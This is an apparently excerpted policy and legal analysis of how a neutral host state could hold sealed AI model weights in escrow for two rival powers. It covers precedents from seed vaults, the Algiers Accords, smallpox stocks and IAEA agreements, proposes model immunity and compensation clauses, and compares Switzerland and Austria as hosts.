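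The best-known withdrawals began in 2015, during the Syrian civil war, after the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) lost normal access to its gene bank near Aleppo. ICARDA first took back about 38,000 of its samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed to Svalbard in 2017. It made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019.

The system worked well, but the case was legally easy because ICARDA wanted its own seeds and nobody had a competing right to them. If the Syrian government had been the depositor, Norway might have had to decide who had the authority to sign for it. If B wanted to open A's deposit under Svalbard's rules, A could refuse, as it could with a data embassy.

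The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's main physical failure came in 2016, when meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel and froze there without reaching the seeds. Norway later rebuilt the tunnel.

### Money between the United States and Iran

The Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 are the clearest example of enemies using a neutral custodian. Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen roughly $12 billion of Iranian assets. Neither government wanted to carry out its side of the deal first, so Algeria acted as intermediary and its central bank became the escrow agent, with an account at the Bank of England in London.

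The United States moved almost $8 billion into that account. The hostages left Iran on 20 January, the day after the two governments accepted the terms. Once Algeria certified their departure, its central bank released the money. About $3.7 billion repaid bank loans to Iran, $1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts, and Iran received about $2.9 billion.

The account was in London but belonged to Algeria's central bank, not Iran. This helped protect the money, because the United Kingdom's State Immunity Act 1978 shields a foreign central bank's property from execution. Creditors do pursue money held this way. A contractor, for example, tried to freeze a NATO headquarters' escrow account.

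The harder legal problem was in the United States, where American companies had sued Iran and persuaded courts to attach its assets, that is, to order them held to pay any eventual judgment. President Carter cancelled those attachments by executive order and told the banks to transfer the assets. President Reagan then suspended claims that could go to a new Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague.

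Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran's atomic energy organization owed it about $3.4 million, challenged the orders. The Supreme Court upheld them in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* in July 1981. A federal emergency-powers statute authorized the president to cancel the attachments, and the companies had never held an unconditional right to the assets because the government had allowed the attachments only under a licence it could revoke. The court upheld the suspension of the claims because presidents had long settled claims against foreign states, Congress had accepted the practice, and the companies could take their cases to the tribunal.

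A should therefore act before anyone sues. Its legislature could provide that any court order affecting a planned deposit is provisional and lapses when the government certifies the transfer. It should also give claimants another forum. For example, an author who wanted A's training records for a copyright case might be able to go to a special tribunal with access to a copy kept in A. The Supreme Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, so a government that skipped these steps could not count on the same result.

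The accords also set aside $1 billion in a separate account to pay American claimants who won at the tribunal. Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. In 2000, the tribunal found that Iran had failed to do so for years. An AI deposit would resemble this obligation, which lasted for decades, more than the original exchange, which took about a day.

### Why smallpox never went to a neutral country

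The world's remaining official stocks of smallpox virus are in two national laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over to the United States or the Soviet Union, and no neutral vault took custody of the official stocks.

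The two laboratories that store the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, each operate under their own country's law. World Health Organization (WHO) teams inspect both, normally every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research. But the WHO does not own the virus and cannot remove it. The World Health Assembly, the organization's governing body, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying both stocks, then postponed it repeatedly. The inspections depend on the host countries' continued cooperation, and in January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO.

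Inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. In 2014, US government staff found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox in a storage room near Washington, and at least two contained live virus. Custody of the material also matters less when someone can recreate it from information. Canadian researchers showed in 2017 that they could build horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail.

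This is an awkward precedent for a neutral AI depository, because two rivals holding something dangerous that both valued kept it at home and let inspectors visit. A and B may well prefer the same arrangement, especially for models they still use, but A could then shut the inspectors out when B most wanted to see the model.

### What changes when the deposit is a file

Inspectors at the uranium bank can detect missing uranium by counting and weighing the cylinders, which hold about 1.5 tonnes each, and sampling their contents. Norway can likewise count its boxes of seeds. A thief who copies a 4-terabyte model leaves the original unchanged, so checking its hash would not reveal the theft.

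If C returns A's drives after ten years with the seals intact, A knows that it has the right file but cannot be sure that nobody copied it. B learns even less, because in the ordinary version of the deal A kept its original. Encryption makes a stolen copy less dangerous, but a thief could keep the copy and wait for a chance to get enough key shares. Since A does not need the drives back, C could destroy them in front of both sides, along with the hardware that holds the key shares.

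Microbes are the closest match to an AI model, because a laboratory can grow any number of copies from one sample. The Budapest system doesn't prevent this copying and relies on law to control what recipients do. A and B should be stricter and run any agreed test inside the depository, so that B gets the result without getting the model.

| Existing rule | Precedent | Does it carry over to AI? | What would need to change |
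|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from courts, searches and new legislation | Uranium bank | Yes | It should expressly cover files the custodian holds but does not own |
| Host must let material leave | Uranium bank | Yes | Notice should be much shorter than 90 days, and the duty should cover opening the deposit inside C |
| No withdrawal during a fixed period | Budapest Treaty | Yes | The period should match the AI agreement |
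| Release on an outside body's certificate | Budapest Treaty and Algiers Accords | Yes | A should receive notice before the release |
| Replacement of a failed deposit | Budapest Treaty | Yes, with a hash | The new file must match the hash recorded on the first day |
| Request that states limit export restrictions | Budapest Treaty | No | A and B need a binding duty to license agreed deposits |
| Withdrawal by the depositor alone | Svalbard | No | Withdrawal should require joint consent or a panel's decision |
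| Cancellation of court orders against the asset | Algiers Accords | Yes, under A's own law | A should legislate before claimants sue, and give them another forum |
| Inspection in the owner's own laboratory | Smallpox | As a fallback | B needs a remedy if A stops admitting inspectors |
| Counting the stock and returning it | Uranium bank and Svalbard | Only to show that the file is unchanged | Encryption, split keys and witnessed destruction have to limit the damage from copying |

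## Drafting the immunity clauses and the remedies that go with them

Most of the clauses that A and B need from C have been in use for decades. The United Nations (1946) wrote its Convention on Privileges and Immunities for every member state to join, so the text is short and general. The IAEA's headquarters agreement with Austria, signed in December 1957, was negotiated with a single host and covers details as small as snow removal. It appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959).

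Both texts were written with organizations in mind that keep their own papers in their own buildings. A depository would keep other people's secrets, possibly on other people's machines, and some of the old wording does not cover this.

### Premises and local law

The 1946 convention makes the UN's premises inviolable in one short sentence. The Austrian agreement is more detailed. Without the director general's consent, no Austrian official may enter the IAEA's headquarters on official duty, and nobody may serve court papers or seize private property there. The reference to private property would be useful for the depository, because a bailiff might come to seize a model that belongs to its developer.

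These protections cover only the places the parties have agreed to include. If the depository had offices in C's capital and a vault in a mountain two hours away, the agreement would have to cover the vault too. The IAEA runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, and lists a separate agreement with Austria about them, which its board approved in 1982.

Austrian law applies inside the headquarters except where the agreement provides otherwise. One exception, worth copying almost word for word, lets the IAEA make the regulations it needs to do its work there, and any Austrian law that conflicts with them has no effect on the premises. If Austria thinks the agency has gone too far, the dispute goes to arbitration, and the regulation stands in the meantime. Under the same clause, if C later outlawed possessing certain models, the depository could issue a regulation permitting sealed deposits,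 and C would have to win an arbitration before its police could enforce the new law in the vault.

C will want something in return. Under the Austrian agreement, the IAEA must prevent people who are avoiding arrest or court papers from using its headquarters as a refuge. The depository could shelter files in the same way. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit might deposit its training records and tell the judge that they were out of reach. The agreement should therefore protect only deposits that both A and B have approved, and it should require a developer that deposits training records to keep a copy at home, where A's courts can reach it.

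### Documents that belong to someone else

The 1946 convention protects the UN's archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. The Austrian agreement uses nearly the same phrase and adds examples ranging from manuscripts to sound recordings. Other agreements are less detailed. For example, a seat agreement for an Interpol academy, published by the Austrian Parliament, has a one-line article on archives.

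"Held by it" covers a sealed model well enough if the model is on the depository's own drives in its own vault. The phrase is less clear when the model is on rented servers, because the file belongs to A's developer and the machine belongs to a cloud company. The depository's lawyers would argue that the depository holds the file through the cloud company, much as a person keeps furniture in a rented storage unit. A claimant's lawyers would reply that the cloud company holds it. No court seems to have settled the point.

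| | On the depository's own drives | On a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| The depository's own records | Covered: they belong to it and it holds them | Covered: they belong to it |
| A's sealed model | Covered: the depository holds it | Doubtful: it belongs to the developer, and the cloud company may be the holder |

The words "wherever located" protect archives in any place, but they do not settle the doubt about whether the file is part of the archives. Even with a better definition, C's police could take a warrant to the cloud company, which has no immunity of its own and might hand over the file before the depository heard about it. Drives are cheap, so the depository has little reason to put deposits on rented machines. It could still use rented machines for email and payroll.

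A Canadian case contains the fullest recent judicial reading of an archives clause. The World Bank had investigated allegations that people at SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company, were planning to bribe Bangladeshi officials over a $2.9 billion bridge project. It gave some of its findings to the Canadian police, who used them to obtain wiretaps and then brought charges. The accused wanted the bank's files to challenge the wiretaps. A particular reason was that the investigating police officer had lost his emails because of a computer problem, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* (2016). The trial judge ordered two senior World Bank investigators to come to court and produce documents.

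The Supreme Court of Canada set that order aside in *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). It held that "archives" means the bank's entire collection of stored documents, and that inviolability protects the collection from compelled production as well as from search and seizure. The bank cannot waive this protection, but a copy of a document that it sends outside is no longer part of the archives.

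The House of Lords drew a similar line in an earlier English case, *Shearson Lehman v. Maclaine Watson (No. 2)*, reported in 1988. The International Tin Council, an organization of states based in London, had run out of money in 1985 while trying to hold up the price of tin, and its creditors sued. The House of Lords held that documents the council had given to outsiders, or even to its own member states, were no longer part of its protected archives, but that a document an employee passed on without authority kept its protection. The second rule would not help much with stolen weights, because it could keep a leaked file out of evidence, but a thief has no reason to submit the file to a court.

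The rule about copies matters more, because a copy of A's model sent to an outside data centre for testing would lose its archive protection on arrival. This is another reason to run tests inside the vault. The Canadian court's broad reading of "archives" suggests that a file of model weights could qualify, but it binds only Canadian courts. C's judges might consider a model more like a machine than a document, so the agreement should expressly name weights and key shares as archives.

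*Wallace* also shows how strong archive immunity can disadvantage criminal defendants. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in the case, argued that an organization whose investigation leads to criminal charges should not be able to withhold its files from the defence, which might need them to show innocence (BCCLA). *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016), by the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that future defendants are unlikely to see the details of such an investigation. The *Wallace* defendants did not need the files in the end, because a judge excluded the wiretap evidence in 2017 and the prosecution collapsed.

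If a panel tested A's deposit and announced that A had cheated, A would want the test logs, but the depository could withhold them as inviolable. The agreement between A and B should give the accused state a right to every record of the test.

### Keeping creditors away from a deposit

Immunity from execution depends on how the agreement defines property. The 1946 convention protects the UN's "property and assets" from legal process, search and confiscation, but doesn't define them to include property that belongs to others. A creditor of A's developer could argue that the model is the developer's asset and so isn't covered by the depository's immunity. The Austrian agreement is safer because, like the Kazakh one, it also covers property that the IAEA only holds or administers, as long as it does so "in furtherance of its statutory functions". If the depository's agreement used this wording,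 its founding treaty would have to list the custody of sealed models among its functions.

The closest case to date is *Supreme Site Services and Others* (2020), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that concerned an escrow account. Supreme, a group of fuel companies, had supplied NATO's mission in Afghanistan under contracts with SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. In November 2013, a year before the contracts expired, Supreme and a regional NATO headquarters in the Netherlands agreed to put money aside for final claims. NATO would own the money, and Supreme would have no right to it, until a working group approved a payment. After audits, Supreme repaid about $122 million that NATO had overpaid, and this went into the escrow account at a bank in Brussels.

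The working group approved no payments to Supreme. Supreme sued in the Netherlands in December 2015. In April 2016, without hearing from SHAPE, a Dutch judge authorized Supreme to freeze up to $218 million in the account. The freeze took effect in Brussels four days later.

SHAPE applied to lift the freeze in March 2017. It relied on a 1952 protocol that, with narrow exceptions, forbids seizing or attaching an allied headquarters' property or funds. The Limburg District Court (2017) lifted the freeze in June and forbade Supreme to try again on the same grounds. An appeal court agreed two weeks later, and a Belgian court then gave effect to the decisions in Brussels. Supreme had argued that NATO gave up its immunity by setting up the escrow account. The appeal court rejected this because a waiver has to be express, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities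 of NATO Supreme Headquarters*.

In February 2017 the district court agreed to hear Supreme's main claim for payment, but in December 2019 the appeal court reversed that decision, holding that SHAPE was immune from suit. Supreme took both disputes to the Dutch Supreme Court, which has a long record of upholding such immunity.

SHAPE therefore won the dispute over the account, but it had no access to the frozen money for more than 14 months. It caused much of the delay by waiting 11 months to apply to the court. But even the three months the court then took would be too long if B had accused A of cheating and a panel had ordered the deposit opened. The agreement should forbid provisional orders as well as final ones, and require C's judges to notify the depository before considering any request that affects a deposit.

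A depository might also have to send lawyers to a foreign court to undo an order against drives in C. When a Dutch judge froze money in Belgium, the Dutch Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether only Belgian courts could lift the freeze, and the CJEU held that they had no exclusive right to do so. *CJEU Rules on Jurisdiction to Lift Cross-Border Provisional Attachments* (2021), a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), goes further and doubts that any court except the one that granted the order could set it aside under the EU's rules. The CJEU also held, as ASIL reports, that a plea of immunity does not stop a court from examining its own jurisdiction. To avoid such foreign proceedings, C should promise not to enforce foreign orders against deposits, and A and B should promise that their own courts will not issue any.

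Ownership also differs, because NATO owned the money in the Brussels account, whereas A's developer would probably still own its model. If one of the developer's creditors tried to seize the model, the depository would be in the bank's position, a third party holding somebody else's asset. The clause has to protect the deposit no matter who owns it or whose debt is involved.

A court may also try to force the depository to act by fining it for every day it refuses. In 2024, the Dutch Supreme Court found no customary rule of international law against imposing such penalties on a foreign state. The case, which van der Plas discusses in *Staatsimmuniteit in relatie tot vertrouwelijke documenten en een op te leggen dwangsom*, concerned confidential documents. The court also repeated that a state must plead immunity from jurisdiction before it argues the merits. The depository's lawyers should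 likewise plead immunity first, and the agreement should rule out the fines.

The first model clause combines these points:

> The archives of the Depository include all sealed deposits, key shares, access logs and storage devices that the Depository holds, or that another person holds for it, whoever owns them. The host state's authorities and courts shall not search, seize, copy, attach or freeze the archives, even provisionally. They shall not enforce a foreign order to do so, or penalize anyone for refusing to produce the archives.

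### Moving deposits and ending the agreement

Under both model texts, the host's import and export restrictions do not apply to articles that the organization imports or exports for official use. But a customs officer may not regard an upload as an "article", and if A's developer ships the drives, the depository is not the exporter. The exemption in the agreement with C should therefore cover any transfer to or from the depository, by any means and by any sender.

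The IAEA may also send sealed bags that have the same immunities as diplomatic bags. A depository with that right could carry a model into C in a bag that C's customs officers may not open. But the Austrian agreement binds only Austria. A's export laws would still apply before the bag left A, and D's customs officers would have to respect the bag's immunity only if D had agreed to.

The Austrian agreement is strongest on termination. It ends only if both sides agree or if the IAEA moves its permanent headquarters out of Austria, and even then the provisions needed for an orderly departure continue to apply. This is much better for a custodian than Kazakhstan's ten-year terms or Luxembourg's six months' notice to the ICRC. If C refuses to bind itself forever to something as contentious as a vault of AI models, A and B should ask for a fixed term that outlasts their own agreement by at least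 two years.

The immunities should continue until the last deposit has gone. Otherwise, a creditor could wait for the agreement to expire and then seize the drives. If no new host is ready when the agreement expires, destroying the drives is a sensible default, unless A has already destroyed its working copies. To cover that case, the parties should choose a reserve host at the outset.

The second clause also deals with the danger that C will stall an agreed release by withholding a permit:

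> The host state shall allow any opening, test, transfer or destruction of a deposit that the Depository certifies as authorized, and shall not require a permit or licence for it. This article and the immunities in this agreement shall remain in force after the agreement terminates, until the Depository certifies that no deposit remains in the host state.

A and B should attach a fire-and-safety annex to this clause, because C will reasonably want to know if someone plans to shred hardware or run a powerful computer on its territory.

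### Clauses that need fewer changes

| Subject | Existing wording | Change for a depository |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | The UN convention bans censorship and allows codes. The Austrian agreement also bans interception and other interference. | Cover uploads of deposits and key shares expressly |
| Protection | Austria must exercise due diligence against intruders and police the boundary. It sends police inside only on request. | Add a duty to warn of planned thefts and cyberattacks |
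| Utilities | In a shortage, Austria must treat the IAEA's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies. | Give priority to alarms, cameras and the hardware that holds key shares, since drives in storage need no power |
| The host's security worries | Austria must approach the IAEA and settle any precautions by mutual agreement. | Keep deposits sealed and in place during the talks |
| Disputes with the host | Three arbitrators decide. The first two have six months to agree on a chair before an outside judge can appoint one. | Add an emergency arbitrator who can rule within days |
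| Better terms for others | Austria must offer the IAEA any more favourable terms that it gives another intergovernmental organization. | None |

Six months may be acceptable in a tax dispute, but if C's police were already outside the vault, the depository would need a ruling that week. The procedure in the 1946 convention would be even slower, because it sends disputes between the UN and a member state to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both sides agree in advance to accept.

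The provision on security concerns could be very useful, because a government with no lawful way to raise its fears about a frontier model may act on them without asking. Under the Austrian wording, C would have to go to the depository first and could not impose a solution.

### When deposited weights leak

In the sixth year of the agreement, the model that A's developer deposited turns up on a file-sharing site. The developer had spent $3 billion on the model and deposited it because A's government ordered the transfer. It suspects that an employee of the depository copied the drives and helped someone collect enough key shares. The developer sues the depository in C, and the depository pleads immunity. The judge dismisses the case, which is the correct ruling under either of the model texts.

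There are good reasons for that result. A trial would require evidence about locks, access logs and guards, some of which would help someone plan another theft. The developer might win damages large enough to bankrupt the depository, which B also relies on. If A wanted to escape its obligations, it could also use a friendly developer's lawsuit as a pretext to obstruct the depository. B would have no reason to trust A's judges or, perhaps, C's.

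The developer also has a strong case, because it has lost an asset it was forced to hand over to a custodian it did not choose. A depository that never has to pay for its mistakes has less reason to spend money on avoiding them. Developers who expected no redress would lobby A against the whole scheme, or deposit something other than their best model.

Under European human rights law, whether a court may uphold an organization's immunity can depend partly on whether claimants have another way to protect their rights. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two programmers whom outside firms had placed at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt asked German courts to recognize them as the agency's employees. The German courts held that the agency was immune. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a court. It treated as a material factor whether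 the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights, and found that they could go to the agency's own appeals board or pursue the firms that had hired them out.

SHAPE failed this test at first instance. Supreme's only route was the working group under the escrow agreement, whose members were linked to the two NATO headquarters. Kelley Drye reports that the district court did not accept it as a reasonable alternative. The appeal court still upheld SHAPE's immunity, and Conflict of Laws' *The SHAPE v Supreme litigation* notes that, as a result, no independent arbiter had tested the merits of Supreme's claims.

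An organization can sometimes keep its immunity even when the claimant has no other remedy. The Dutch courts had barred relatives of victims of the Srebrenica massacre from suing the UN, and no other court could hear that claim, but in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint. That case was about peacekeeping under the Security Council's authority, however, and a depository should not expect the same deference in a dispute over lost property. If C belongs to the European human rights system, as most of the obvious candidates do, giving the developer a real alternative will also protect the depository, because C's judges will find it easier to uphold its immunity.

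The United States has narrowed immunity in a different way. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen in India sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm over damage they blamed on a coal-fired power station it helped finance. The US Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that a 1945 statute gives international organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover certain commercial activities in the United States. The plaintiffs still lost when the case returned to the lower courts, because their claim mainly concerned events in India.

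A US judge might see a depository as rather commercial if it charged developers for storage at an American backup site. The court noted, however, that an organization's founding treaty can provide for broader immunity. If the United States is one of the depositor states, the treaty should grant that immunity explicitly, and the US should give it effect in domestic law.

### Arbitration, a compensation fund and waiver

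*Aansprakelijkheid van internationale organisaties* (2015), by the Dutch government's Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, distinguishes between procedures at the international level, within the organization and in national courts. The developer normally cannot use international procedures unless its government takes up the case, and immunity bars it from national courts. The depository therefore has to create its own remedy.

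The UN and IAEA texts both require the organization to provide for settling private-law disputes, but they do not specify how. This duty can be weak in practice. When Haitians sought compensation for the cholera epidemic that began in 2010, which scientists traced to UN peacekeepers, the UN declared in 2013 that it could not receive the claims under its provision. American courts then upheld the UN's immunity.

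A depository should commit to arbitration before a dispute arises. The deposit contract could name an existing body, such as the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, to appoint arbitrators with no ties to the depository or its members. Hearings could be closed, and the arbitrators could examine access logs in the vault.

Proving that the leak came from the depository would still be hard, because it might have come from the developer's own servers. The arbitrators should be able to draw conclusions against the depository if logs are missing or seals are broken. Even then, a developer with a valid claim may lose.

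Arbitration also covers only people who have agreed to it. A patient whose medical records were in leaked training data would have no contract with the depository, and neither would a hospital that criminals attacked with the stolen model. The agreement could let outsiders file claims, but thousands might do so after a serious leak. And even if the developer wins, it cannot seize the depository's property to collect the award, because the depository is immune from execution.

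A compensation fund would solve the problem of collection. The Tin Council had no such fund. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that its member states did not owe its debts, and its creditors eventually settled for a fraction of their claims. International funds already pay for oil spills from tankers, up to a fixed limit. A and B could each put in $100 million before the first deposit and promise to refill the fund after any payment. Iran failed to top up its account for American claimants, which shows that the money should be in place early and that a state in arrears should lose something it values, such as its vote on the budget.

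A fund of $200 million would still pay the developer less than a tenth of what it spent. A and B could raise the limit, but neither is likely to insure every frontier model at full cost. The developer's best chance of recovering the rest may be from its own government, which ordered the deposit. A could promise by law to compensate the developer and then bring its own claim against the depository. In *Dames & Moore*, the US Supreme Court likewise left companies free to seek compensation from the US government if the suspension of their claims turned out to be a taking of property. No payment would get the weights back. B's loss is also hard to price, because B may now face a stolen copy of A's best model.

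The thief should also face trial. Both model texts give staff immunity only for official acts, and stealing an AI model is plainly not one. But senior officials receive a diplomat's immunity, which covers private acts too. At the IAEA, this immunity extends down to professional grade P-5, well below the director general. The person in charge of the vault might therefore be among the hardest to prosecute.

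The UN's secretary-general must waive immunity when, in the secretary-general's own judgment, it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the organization. The IAEA's director general has a similar power over the agency's staff. If the depository's director had this power, a director whose security had just failed might be tempted to decide that a public trial would harm the depository. If the director is the suspect, a council on which A and B hold vetoes may never agree to a waiver. An independent panel should therefore decide by a short deadline, and waiver should be compulsory if the panel finds reasonable grounds to suspect theft.

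Prosecutors will also need the access logs. On the Canadian court's reading, the depository could not waive the immunity of its archives, but it could voluntarily hand over copies. The agreement should require it to do so, but only for records of who entered the vault and what they did there.

Compulsory waiver would not help if outside hackers took the model or if the staff were careless. An employee who had fled to D would be safe unless D agreed to extradition. If B's intelligence service had recruited the thief, a trial in C might produce a conviction and embarrassing testimony, but it would not hold B responsible. A would have to raise B's role under the agreement between them, which should treat theft from the vault as a breach.

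The third model clause joins the remedies together, because each is much weaker alone:

> The Depository shall submit any claim for the loss or disclosure of a deposit to binding arbitration by arbitrators independent of it and its members, and shall pay awards from a fund that its members maintain at [amount]. If an independent panel finds reasonable grounds to suspect that an official of any rank has stolen or disclosed a deposit, the Depository shall waive that official's immunity within 14 days and give investigators copies of the relevant access logs.

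Developers will object to the limit on the fund, and directors will object to the words "of any rank". A and B should compromise on the limit before the words "of any rank", because a developer can insure against part of its loss, but nobody outside the depository can discipline the people who run the vault.

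## Choosing the host state: Switzerland, Austria and other candidates

Good immunity clauses are worth little if the state that signs them can't or won't honor them. The most important pair of depositors would be the United States (A) and China (B), which have most of the world's strongest models. Either can rule out a host by refusing to deposit anything there, so the host must be acceptable to both. A host can be weak on one of the other criteria if it makes up for it elsewhere.

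The host state, C, should meet five criteria. Its government should be able to grant immunities quickly, preferably without a new act of parliament. It should be free of obligations to a bloc such as the European Union (EU) or NATO, because the bloc's rules may override C's promises. It needs police and a counter-intelligence service that can protect the vault. Its surveillance law matters because the state could monitor the depository's staff through their phones when they are at home. C should also have a record of hosting international bodies, ideally including some that its allies came to dislike.

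A host state's neutrality helps it gain acceptance, but the legal duties of neutrality are limited. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state must stay out of wars between other states and must not let either side move troops across its territory. These rules impose few duties in peacetime and do not forbid economic sanctions, so a neutral host could lawfully take either side in a trade dispute between the United States and China.

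### Swiss law on hosting

Switzerland has the clearest hosting law of the candidates. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lists 13 kinds of institution that may receive privileges and immunities. These include inviolability of premises, property and archives, and immunity from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments. Every institution must be non-profit, which rules out a commercial escrow agent, and must work in international relations and be of "special interest to Switzerland". The other tests depend on the legal form A and B choose.

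| Form of the depository | Category in the Swiss act | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty organization | Intergovernmental organization | None |
| Smaller body set up under the AI treaty | Secretariat or other treaty body | The treaty must give it tasks in carrying out that treaty |
| Foundation that the AI treaty recognizes | International institution | It needs a structure like an intergovernmental organization's and functions of a governmental kind |
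| Foundation without that recognition | Other international body, by exception | It must work closely with states or international organizations on tasks normally theirs, play a key role in its field and have wide recognition |
| Ordinary non-governmental organization | None | It cannot receive immunities |

The private foundation is the quickest of the promising forms, but a carelessly designed depository could fall into the last row, because the act defines a non-governmental organization as an association or foundation under Swiss law with an international membership and a public purpose. Switzerland has, however, recognized Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as an international institution even though it is a Swiss foundation. A and B should name their foundation and its tasks in their own treaty before they approach the Swiss government.

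The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, grants the immunities and can conclude the agreement itself. For any agreement lasting a year or more, it must first consult the canton where the depository would sit and the neighbouring cantons. In exceptional cases it can also grant some or all of the immunities without an agreement, under a change it announced in *Federal Council approves amendment to Host State Ordinance* (2018). Such a grant could protect the first drives while lawyers finished the agreement, but it would be a poor long-term arrangement because Switzerland could withdraw it without breaking a treaty.

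Even under a full agreement, if the Federal Council finds that an institution has abused its privileges, it may revoke them or rescind the agreement. The Swiss government would then be judging an institution it hosts, perhaps during a panic about what was in the vault. A and B should insist that arbitrators decide any accusation of abuse, and that the immunities continue until the arbitrators rule.

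The act is also vague about moving a deposit out of the country. Its list of privileges includes freedom to transfer "funds, currencies, cash and other movable property", which might cover a drive but is unlikely to cover an upload, and it does not mention export controls. Switzerland sets its own export rules, so it can exempt the depository without outside approval. But parliament might have to approve the exemption, which would slow the process somewhat.

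The Swiss government can also help by offering interest-free building loans, repayable over up to 50 years, and by ordering extra police protection. It must ensure that a body with a headquarters agreement has a satisfactory way of settling private-law disputes, so Swiss negotiators would probably ask for the arbitration that a developer needs anyway.

### Swiss neutrality after the sanctions on Russia

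After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland hesitated briefly, then largely adopted the EU's sanctions under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Moscow put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states. That August, it refused to let the Swiss represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, on the grounds that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

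The refusal is a warning for escrow, because both sides must consent to a depository, just as they must when a third state represents one enemy in the other's capital. Switzerland lost the Moscow role before it began, but a depository could lose one side's trust years into the arrangement, when it already holds the drives.

Supporters of stricter neutrality, led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, tried to write it into the constitution. CP24's *Swiss reject tighter neutrality rules in referendum backed by right-wing populist party* (2026) reports that 70% of voters and a majority in each of the 26 cantons rejected the plan on 27 September 2026. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland would remain neutral and keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

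A depository might have been slightly safer if the initiative had passed. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* explains that it would have barred sanctions on states at war, apart from United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. The United States and China can both veto sanctions in the Security Council, so Switzerland could hardly have sanctioned either of them during a war. But the text covered only states at war, so the Swiss government would have been as free as it is now to join sanctions in a peacetime dispute over chips. A and B should therefore ask for a specific promise that no Swiss sanctions will apply to the deposits, the depository's suppliers, or the officials who come to open a deposit.

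Swiss voters are a separate risk. Any campaign that collects 100,000 signatures in 18 months can force a vote on changing the constitution, and a vault of foreign AI models would be easy to campaign against. The depositors can also apply economic pressure, and neutrality does not protect a host from it. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on most Swiss goods, and the Swiss government spent months negotiating it down.

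American and Chinese officials still meet in Geneva, though a weekend of talks takes less trust than leaving a model in Switzerland for ten years. They held their first intergovernmental talks on AI there in May 2024 and negotiated over tariffs there in May 2025. Both meetings took place after the sanctions decision that angered Russia, so China does not seem to share Moscow's view, or at least does not act on it.

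### Crypto AG and Swiss secrecy

Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, some of which chose the company because it was Swiss. From 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned it and rigged machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded later that year that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company.

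China was never a customer, but its negotiators will probably bring up the case. It is most relevant to hardware. Each side would encrypt its own model before shipping it, so a rigged Swiss machine could not expose the weights as such machines exposed those customers' messages. The locks, the cameras and the device that holds the depository's key share are more vulnerable. Both sides should choose random samples of each and take them apart, whichever country makes them.

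Two articles of the Swiss Criminal Code could both protect the depository and hinder it. One of them, Article 271, makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. It can apply to a lawyer who gathers evidence in Switzerland for an American court, which would help keep litigants away from the vault. But it could also apply to Chinese inspectors who came to open the American deposit. The Swiss authorities can give permission, and the headquarters agreement should give it in advance to anyone taking part in an authorized opening.

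Article 273 makes it a crime to pass business secrets to foreign governments, organizations or companies. The secret needs some connection with Switzerland, which a model that arrives in a sealed box may not have. The connection would be easier to argue if the developer had a research office in Zurich. A developer that objected to a panel's release order might ask Swiss prosecutors to act against the people who carried it out. The depository's staff could plead immunity for official acts, but visiting technicians might have no immunity. The agreement should provide that an authorized release is not an offence under either article.

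Swiss surveillance law may also become stricter. In 2025 the government consulted on rules that would require more online services to identify their users and to keep data about their communications for six months. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, objected and began moving some of its servers abroad. A treaty could exempt the depository's own systems, but not the services its employees use at home. Swiss intelligence can also search cross-border cable traffic if it obtains approval. It could not read an encrypted model, but it could see that a very large upload had arrived, so A and B may prefer to send physical drives.

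### Austria's record and its spies

Austria has hosted the bodies that most resemble an AI depository. It declared permanent neutrality in a constitutional law of 26 October 1955, promising to join no military alliance and allow no foreign military bases. Vienna became the seat of the IAEA two years later. Since 1997 it has also housed the commission preparing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, whose data centre collects readings from monitoring stations around the world.

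The commission is an encouraging precedent for this pair of depositors. The United States and China have signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. The data centre has nevertheless operated for decades in a city that both accept. But it shares its readings with all the member states, so it has little of the secrecy problem that A and B would create.

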